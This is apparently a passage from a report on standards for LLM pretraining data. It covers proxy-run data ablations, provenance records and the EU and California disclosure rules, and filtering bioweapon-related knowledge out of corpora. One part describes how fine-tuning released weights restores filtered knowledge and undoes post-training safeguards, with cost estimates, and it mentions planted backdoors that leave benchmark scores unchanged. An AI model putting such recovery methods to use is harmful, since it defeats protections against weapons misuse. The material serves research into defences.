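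The method depends on datasets ranking in roughly the same order whether the models trained on them are small or large. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, tested this for mixtures of general text, mathematics and code. They trained 96 reference models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens of a different random mixture, and checked how well proxy runs that used less compute predicted the ranking of the reference models. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

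| Tokens per proxy run | General language | Code | Mathematics | Average | Average among the best quarter of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Short runs were good at predicting which mixtures would help with mathematics but bad at predicting general language scores. They were also much worse at ranking the best mixtures, which are the ones a builder has to choose between. When the team fitted a regression to 112 of the proxy runs that used the least compute, the mixture it recommended had an average rank of 38 against the 96 reference models, while equal shares of every dataset had an average rank of about 37. The recommended mixture ranked 21st in mathematics, up from 57th with equal shares,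 but 52nd in general language, down from 9th. That fall in rank reflected a score difference of only 0.3 percentage points, so much of the disagreement about general language may be noise.

The paper proposes training one model on each dataset, then averaging the models' parameters in the proportions of the mixture. This achieved an average correlation of 0.81 with about a sixth of the training compute of the best proxies in the table.

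The settings of the small runs matter as well. The most important one is the learning rate $\eta$, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In the experiments of Wang, Wu and colleagues, DCLM beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one. Their explanation starts from the change in validation loss after a single training step:

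$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla \ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top}H\,\nabla \ell.$$

The first term measures whether the training data and the validation text push the model in the same direction. The second depends on the curvature $H$ of the validation loss and matters more as the steps get larger, because it contains $\eta^2$. A dataset that is better on the first term alone can therefore be worse overall when the steps are large.

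The remedy is to train the proxies with a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. With this change, models of 125 million parameters ranked 23 datasets in nearly the same order as carefully tuned models of 1 billion parameters (correlation above 0.95). These rankings were based on loss, though, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on generic text correlates poorly with performance on later tasks. Benchmark accuracy can't simply replace loss, because at small scale it is often no better than chance.

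These tests compare small models with somewhat larger ones. Marin's large model has 535 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token, and nobody is likely to train a second model of that size just to check a ranking. An earlier Marin model with 32 billion parameters reused a mixture and training schedule that had worked at 8 billion, and the team found that they mostly carried over. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the ranking held, because the team didn't train a model on a rival mixture at the larger size.

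There is good evidence that the ranking of filtered and unfiltered data depends on the computing budget. Mohri and colleagues applied five filters to 670 million tokens of Common Crawl text, keeping between 2 and 50 percent of it. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text gave the best results if training went on long enough. They repeated the comparison for one of the filters with larger samples, and estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool would start to produce better models than its filtered version at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. This is a big extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample.

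At more ordinary compute budgets, filtering still helps. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that, for models with up to 12.6 billion parameters, up to ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass over the ten times larger dataset it was filtered from. The two results are compatible, because a model has little chance to learn from the weaker documents in a single pass. Together, they mean that how well a filter works depends on the size of the model and the length of training, so a corpus that performed best in 2024 may be too heavily filtered for a much larger run.

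### What the benchmarks miss

The main objection to this standard is that it detects a defect only if the defect changes a score. Suppose a corpus contains thousands of false pages about a particular drug. If no benchmark has a question about that drug, deleting the pages won't raise the score, so an ablation gives the builder no reason to delete them. A model with a planted backdoor can also score normally. FineWeb's rule that small models must beat random guessing further limits what the standard can detect, since it rules out tests of anything only large models can do.

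Choosing data by benchmark can also raise scores without improving the model in the way the builder hoped. Mohri and colleagues cite Saada and colleagues, who found that filtering with a quality classifier may improve benchmark results without improving the model's predictions of high-quality text. They also cite Gao (2021), who found that aggressive filtering can hurt performance and suspected Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

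A buyer or regulator also learns little about a corpus's contents from high scores. *Organize the Web* (2025) points out that FineWeb and DCLM came without any summary of their contents. That project sorted web pages by topic and format, and Marin's 40 topics now provide some of the same information. Knowing that a tenth of a corpus is about medicine is useful, but it doesn't show whether the medical pages are accurate.

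Builders can respond to a missing benchmark by adding one. Anyone who cares about Portuguese law can write a test of it, add its score to those the regression predicts, and get a mixture with more useful text on the subject. They can also use loss on a broad collection of text, as Liang does, which covers far more than any set of exam questions. But somebody still has to choose that collection. Mohri and colleagues used two filtered web corpora and one machine-written corpus, so their measure also favors some kinds of text over others.

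The reply works well for abilities that people can name and that small models already have to some degree. It gives a builder a practical way to respond to a complaint, which the EU's requirement that data be free of errors "to the best extent possible" currently does not. It doesn't help with a defect that nobody has thought to test for, or with one that shows up only in a model too large to train twice.

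## Requiring a record of where the data came from

When a defect is discovered only after training, the developer needs to know which documents contain it and where they came from. Advocates of provenance want developers to record the origin of every part of a corpus. Developers can do this without reading the text, because a crawler already has the address of each page it fetches and can log the time automatically. At about 100 bytes each, the addresses of all 18.7 billion documents in Marin's starting corpus would fill roughly 1.9 terabytes, about 2 percent of the space the text takes up.

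Suppose a health website is found to have published invented drug trials for two years. If the corpus records an address and a date for each document, a program can find every page collected from that site in those years. Otherwise, the developer has to search for the claims, however they are worded.

A record also helps people outside the company, as Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) argue in *Sufficiently detailed?*, a proposal for applying the EU's disclosure rule. EU copyright law lets developers mine a text if they had lawful access to it and the rightsholder hasn't opted out. Rightsholders can't check either condition without knowing what the developer used. People also have the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, but that right is hard to exercise when they don't know what the corpus contains. Companies that build on a model could test it for bias more precisely if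 they knew what was in the training data, and researchers can't replicate an experiment on undocumented data.

### What a record contains

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard record called a datasheet, a list of questions and answers that accompanies a dataset. The questions cover the dataset's motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The paper recommends that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they notice problems while they can still avoid them. Its worked examples are a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews, both tiny compared with pretraining corpora. For a web corpus, one datasheet can describe the whole pipeline, but tracing a particular page requires a separate entry for each document.

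Dataset creators tend to skip the questions that matter most for provenance. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of public datasets and found that the sections on collection and processing were the least complete and were often empty, while the sections on uses and motivation were the most complete.

Licence information is also often missing. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. Annotators, with help from legal experts, traced each dataset back to its sources and recorded its licence and other characteristics. Popular hosting sites had omitted the licence in more than 70 percent of cases, and error rates exceeded 50 percent. Tracing the rights to ordinary web pages is likely to be harder, because fine-tuning datasets are small and often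 have known creators.

The Initiative's second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), tracked changes in the terms of service and robots.txt files of about 14,000 web domains that supply major pretraining corpora. A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Within about a year, new restrictions in these files covered at least 5 percent of the tokens in the C4 corpus, and at least 28 percent of those from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4. A record of permission therefore needs a date, because a site that allowed crawling in 2019 may forbid it now.

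### What the EU template requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule also covers open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. The required detail depends on the source:

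| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Other public datasets | General description |
| Data under commercial licence from rightsholders | Whether such licences exist, and the type of media |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own crawling | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour; dates; type of content; main domain names |
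| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services |
| Output of AI models | Names of models on the market, and information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type, measured after filtering. In a corpus the size of Marin's, 3 percent is about 690 billion tokens. A developer with such a corpus wouldn't have to name the Harvard Library collection, which has 242 billion tokens.

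A developer that crawls the web itself must list the top 10 percent of the domain names it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. It can supply the list as a file. Smaller companies must list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers also answer requests about unlisted domains.

The template counts Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that gets all its web pages there has to name the archive but none of the websites. This wouldn't matter much if the developer also said which releases it used, because anyone can look up what a release contains.

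Developers don't have to disclose individual works or the proportions of the mixture. They report the amount of text only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* finds much of Warso and colleagues' proposal in the final template but criticises the broad ranges, because the proposal had called for precise sizes.

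The final part of the form covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It has no question about accuracy. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, won't check whether particular works are in the data, but it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the disclosure rule.

### California's AB 2013

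California enacted its own disclosure law, AB 2013, in September 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI systems for public use. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law aims to let consumers compare systems and judge how far to trust them. Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, these include the datasets' sources, the types of content and any modifications. The law exempts systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

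Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law requires only "high-level" information and doesn't define the term. The law's text also sets no penalty. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published disclosures by the deadline, while xAI sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the law is unconstitutional. OpenAI's document is a short summary that touches on each of the 12 categories, and Anthropic's is more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both as general, with no details of particular datasets. A consumer would struggle to compare two systems using disclosures like these.

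### What developers have published

The largest developers were slow to follow the EU rule. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models, all released after the rule began to apply. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft.

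They graded these five on 242 questions, such as whether the developer had given a contact address or a usable description of a dataset. Each answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the more important questions had more weight. The averages produced two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, got the highest scores, 93 and 97 percent. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33 and 25 percent. In answer to the template's question about whether the developer used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

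These grades don't directly measure legal compliance. Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a developer can lose marks without breaking the law. A company with little to disclose also has an advantage. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little, and got an A for usefulness.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its powers, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had graded the summaries, on average, about C for transparency and C to D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most developers named Common Crawl but not the version. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Some wording was too vague to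 rely on, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The Lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, including ones from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. It also listed 46 models that appeared to lack one. The most detailed summaries still came mostly from small or open projects. Two models from the French company Pleias got A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

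The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens. It lists the large datasets with their licences and links to a full list of the rest. The institute checked which websites blocked common AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed their pages from every crawl back to 2013. However, it ticked "yes" for crawling and for AI-generated data but did not name the crawlers or the models used.

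The Apertus summary lists the web corpus FineWeb-2 under an open data licence, but that licence covers only the collection. The people who wrote the pages still hold the copyright in them, and most never agreed to an open licence.

OpenAI's summaries for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 contain the same passage, which describes the smaller public datasets as "broad, multi-domain text and image datasets" from repositories, online platforms and specialised websites. This description would fit almost any modern corpus. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more specific about crawling. It names Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, and explains how ClaudeBot handles robots.txt and paywalls. But according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* evaluation, Common Crawl is the only dataset the summary describes individually. A website owner could use the summary to block ClaudeBot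 in future but couldn't learn from it whether Anthropic had already used the site.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that hadn't published a summary, how they comply with EU copyright rules.

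The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure, also points to limited openness. It scores companies on 100 indicators covering training data and many other subjects. The average score was 37 in 2023 and rose to 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It then fell to 40 across 13 companies in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), partly because the team added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. This edition also predates most of the EU summaries.

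### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer could go further than keeping records and train only on text whose licence clearly permits it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) tested whether this is feasible by collecting 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, the largest such corpus that its team knew of, and training two 7-billion-parameter models on text from it. The models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, were trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively. They performed comparably to models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2.

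The comparison shows that openly licensed text isn't too dull or too narrow to train a capable model, but it doesn't show whether there is enough of it. At roughly 4 bytes per token, 8 terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, while Marin was trained on 18 trillion and some recent models on 40 trillion. A developer could match those totals by repeating the text, but nine or more passes over all of it would probably help less than new text.

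The Common Pile therefore tests a much stricter rule than a provenance requirement, because a complete record can include copyrighted pages as long as it identifies them. Apertus 1.5 shows that a developer can document most of its sources at 17 trillion tokens, close to the scale of Marin's run, although licensing that much data is harder.

### Trade secrets, cost and false text from known sources

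Developers have a commercial reason to keep their data secret. Patel and Han estimate that better data has saved more computation than better model designs, and if they are right, a good corpus is worth hiding from competitors. But a list of sources reveals much less than a full recipe. A rival that knew all 152 of Marin's datasets would still have to choose the filters and do something like Marin's thousand proxy runs to find a good mixture. The EU template leaves out the exact mixture to protect this commercial interest, and it requires little information about licensed data.

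Some developers may be withholding their sources more from fear of lawsuits than to protect trade secrets. The AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned the data sources at issue in current court cases over AI training. That fear is understandable, but the risk of a claim doesn't make a source a trade secret, and one stated purpose of the EU rule is to help rightsholders bring justified claims. Warso and colleagues argue that trade secrecy shouldn't be a blanket excuse where others have a legitimate interest in the data. Developers can also give sensitive details to the AI Office in confidence. This protects their business, but authors then have to rely on the regulator to look after their interests.

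Filling in the form seems to take modest resources. Tech Policy Press argued in March 2026 that well-funded labs should be able to do it, since much smaller developers such as SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, already had. Reconstructing old records is harder, because a dataset may have passed through several suppliers that each discarded some information. The Commission therefore gives developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to complete the form, and lets them leave gaps if they explain them.

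Even a careful record may not show where a text first appeared, because a crawler logs the address where it found the text. If a newspaper blocks crawlers but another site copies its articles, the copies can enter the corpus under the other site's address. Deduplication can make this worse by keeping the copy and discarding the original. A developer can reduce the problem by storing the address of every duplicate it removes. When a language model rewrites a page, the record should include the page's original address and the name of the model.

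A more basic limitation is that a good record doesn't show whether the text is true. A page that gives Sydney as Australia's capital can have a known author, an exact date and an open licence. Someone can also plant text on a trustworthy site that lets the public edit its pages. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to datasheets, which might prompt a dataset's creators to consider who could have tampered with it. But the creators can only answer from what they know, so their answers would miss a well-hidden attack.

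Provenance records are more useful once someone has found the bad text. If an attacker controlled a site for two weeks in March, the developer can remove just the pages it collected from that site in those weeks. This requires a private log with an entry for every document, since a public summary lists only some of the domains and no individual pages. China's data standards, which require checks on each source, depend on similar records. But cleaning the corpus doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the developer must still retrain the model or correct it another way.

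## Controlling only the data behind a particular hazard

On a narrower view, developers should concentrate on the small part of a corpus that could teach a model something dangerous or shape its behaviour, instead of holding the whole corpus to a general standard of purity. Most false or badly written pages do little damage. A page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may mislead someone, but a clear and correct guide to making a weapon could get people killed, and its accuracy makes it more dangerous. A rule against errors would leave the guide in, and a quality classifier trained to favour educational text might well rank it highly.

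Article 10 of the EU AI Act is hard to apply to a pretraining corpus because the corpus has no single intended purpose. This approach also avoids that difficulty, since a developer can decide that a model shouldn't know how to make a biological weapon without knowing what customers will use the model for. Researchers have tested the approach most thoroughly on dangerous scientific knowledge. Controlling the text that shapes a model's values is a separate problem, because later training affects values too.

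### Building a filter

The developer first has to define the hazard, usually with examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) started from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. The questions are fairly harmless themselves, but people who can answer them tend to know things that would help with biological weapons. The test comes with 24,453 related scientific papers and a contrasting set of 66,360 papers on general biology.

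The team next scanned the whole corpus using little compute. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers, and the team kept 6,178 that were much more typical of the hazardous set. A program then searched 410 million web documents for these terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the corpus without further checks.

A slower classifier can then examine the rest. The team trained one on 198,184 labelled documents. These included papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because a classifier trained only on scientific papers may miss the same knowledge in another form. Building both stages and running them on all the data took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

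Removing the flagged documents is easy, but measuring the effect takes a data ablation, which requires a lot of compute. If the removal works, the model's score for dangerous knowledge should fall while its other scores stay the same.

### Precision and recall in a trillion tokens

Two numbers describe how accurate a filter is. Recall, $r$, is the share of the hazardous text that the filter catches. Precision, $p$, is the share of the removed text that really is hazardous. If a corpus contains $H$ hazardous tokens, the filter misses $(1-r)H$ of them, and the number of harmless tokens it removes by mistake is

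$$rH\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Suppose 0.1 percent of a 1-trillion-token corpus, or 1 billion tokens, is hazardous. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent on a test set that included web pages. At those rates, a filter would remove 980 million hazardous tokens and about 1.25 billion harmless ones. It would miss the other 20 million hazardous tokens, roughly as much text as 150 books.

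The 1.25 billion harmless tokens lost would be only about an eighth of one percent of the corpus, but precision would be far lower in practice than on the test set, where about 36 percent of the documents were hazardous. When the hazard is rarer, a larger share of the flagged documents are false alarms. On the web corpus, the keyword list flagged 8.42 percent of documents. If 0.1 percent of the corpus was hazardous and the list caught 98 percent of that, it flagged about 85 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

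Whether this matters depends on which harmless documents the filter removes. A developer with more text than it can use wouldn't miss 8 percent of it chosen at random, but a list of biological terms mostly removes medicine and biology. The classifier can keep many of these documents, but it then misses more hazardous ones. With a much less strict classifier setting, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94 percent of the web documents. The size of "the small part that is dangerous" therefore depends heavily on where the developer sets the threshold.

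Recall is hard to check on the corpus itself because random samples contain few rare defects. In the example above, only one token in 50,000 is both hazardous and missed by the filter.

### Effects on the trained model

Anthropic tested filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of detecting harmful text, from matching a list of names to giving a large language model written rules. The large language model did best on test documents, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

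The test scores were a poor guide to real data. The team combined the small classifier with the large model in a two-step filter, but the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect their test documents, written by language models, were too different from real pretraining text.

The small classifier worked better alone. Filtering lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge showed no significant drop. The team describes the model only as medium-sized and does not report the share of text removed.

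*Deep Ignorance* reports a larger effect and gives much more detail. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a midtraining stage on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original WMDP-Bio, so they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without presenting the four options together, by checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

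| Filter | Web documents removed | Midtraining documents removed | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with a classifier added in midtraining | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

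The filters removed between 42 and 50 percent of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version, and nearly all of it when the options weren't shown. Filtering did little harm to other abilities. Almost all of the gain in the last column of the bottom row comes from one reading test, so it's weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

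Filtering out whole documents can discard harmless text and still miss hazardous text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because the models it studied, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous abilities. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the other documents contained a few medical sentences, which a document filter leaves in.

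They therefore trained a classifier to label each token. In one version of the method, the model can read the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. In a stricter version, a placeholder also hides them from view. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown,

$$S=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}},$$

where $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation used to train the filtered model and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, $S$ was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with hidden tokens. The larger the model, the bigger the slowdown.

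The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on less related subjects. Starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer can't allow hazardous text in the main corpus and rely on a cleaner midtraining set to fix the problem.

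When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing text more aggressively, and a large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains. But aggressive filtering made all of Rathi and Radford's models somewhat worse at those subjects.

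A model trained without data on a dangerous subject may still be able to learn to refuse questions about it, depending on how the data was filtered. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with hidden tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

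### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing material. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail against this attack because they only block access to knowledge the model still has, and a short round of fine-tuning removes the block. A model that never learned the facts has to learn them first, which should take more data and training.

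*Deep Ignorance* supports this reasoning. Its filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazard quickly undid those safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models.

A newer study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a less encouraging conclusion. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release the weights, and some have removed viral data from training as a precaution.

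The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 percent of the entries. Filtering had little effect on predictions about other proteins, but it greatly reduced how much predictions about viral proteins improved with model size. With a slightly narrower filter, going from the smallest model to the largest brought only 36 percent of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations, compared with 99 percent for other mutations.

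Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, and cost an estimated 47 to 79 US dollars. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

### Why durability differs

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues looked at the dollar cost of undoing it. Filtering can be the most durable safeguard available even if undoing it costs less than 100 dollars of computing. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars. Restoring the largest protein model took more fine-tuning tokens than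 that attack used, although a token of protein sequence isn't equivalent to a token of English text.

Access to the missing data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so the $80 estimate leaves out the cost of finding them. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. That figure may overstate the protection that filtering a web corpus provides, because someone with a similar classifier could collect many of the removed documents again from the public web. It therefore makes sense that the team didn't release the documents it filtered out.

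How durable a filter looks depends even more on how recovery is measured. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical 20 percent of tokens from a corpus and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, the largest filtered model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 3,000 times as much text. A model can probably get much better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, but answering exam questions requires specific facts.

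Filtering's advantage over post-training safeguards also varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a standard method for erasing knowledge, while undoing the version with hidden tokens took 13 times as many. Removing documents therefore does not always give the tenfold advantage found in *Deep Ignorance*.

Nobody knows how these results extend to the largest models. Recovery took more resources for larger protein models, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments the text needed to undo ordinary filtering stayed at about 100,000 tokens as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that filtering misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering must be more extensive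 at larger scale.

Filtering can also leave behind harmful knowledge that ordinary tests don't detect. According to the data company Scale AI, its joint study with Princeton and others found that such knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models trained on filtered data, and that common techniques can recover it.

Developers can try to strengthen a filter. After every 50 normal training steps, Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens of training, which is 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone but still a small amount of text. The model lost little performance on general text. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding deliberately false biology documents in midtraining, which didn't help. On most of their tests, the false documents were more likely to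 raise the model's score on the dangerous questions than to lower it.

### Search tools and Anthropic's later view

A filter can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. Adding a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text, largely prevented them from using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. An AI agent with web search can find such passages itself, although so could a person with the same search tool.

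Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, has since explained why the company decided that filtering wasn't the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only directly relevant text had a fairly small effect on its models' abilities in these areas. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he thought a strong effect would require removing so much chemistry and biology that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools.

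Wei's account fits the modest effect that Chen and colleagues found, but it is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance* because he gave no figures for the text removed or the abilities lost. A filter may lower a model's test score and still leave the model too helpful to someone planning an attack. O'Brien and colleagues, however, kept most of their model's general biology knowledge, partly by replacing the removed midtraining documents with safe scientific ones. Anthropic may have applied a stricter standard, tested a weaker filter, or found that the method works less well on more capable models.

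Anthropic prefers what it calls constitutional classifiers. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that these monitor users' messages and the model's replies, and block harmful content. They are easier to update than a corpus, since the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. They also work when the dangerous information comes from a web search. But they protect only a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

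Filtering therefore matters most for models with downloadable weights. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's model card for its August 2025 open-weight model mentions filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could easily do such work but reveal very little about it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly criticizes model cards for often omitting how much data developers filtered.

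The evidence is also better for some hazards than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Wei thought the tradeoff might be better for subjects with few legitimate uses. Biology is a hard case because the same facts can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon.

None of these experiments tested the view's other claim, that the rest of the corpus needs no standard. The filters removed text on a subject already identified as dangerous but left in false advice about common illnesses, which could harm many more people than will ever try to build a weapon.

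## Can error and representativeness be measured at this scale?

Deciding whether the rest of a corpus needs a standard requires some idea of how much of it is bad. Wu lists factual mistakes, poor grammar, chaotic formatting, social bias and outdated text among the defects of web corpora. A careful reader could spot most of these in a single document, but estimating how common each is across billions of documents is practical for some and nearly impossible for others.

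### What counts as an error

Suppose a program searches a corpus for pages that call Sydney the capital of Australia. It finds a travel page that states this as fact, a quiz book that lists it as a common misconception, and a novel in which a character gets it wrong. Only the travel page is wrong in the ordinary sense. Outdated facts are harder to classify. A 1920 newspaper that places Australia's parliament in Melbourne was correct when it was printed, because parliament didn't move to Canberra until 1927. But a model that learned from it could mislead a tourist today.

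Other defects have little to do with truth. Extraction can garble a page by running a menu into the first paragraph or cutting a sentence in half. Some content is also illegal to hold or distribute.

| Kind of defect | How to test for it | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
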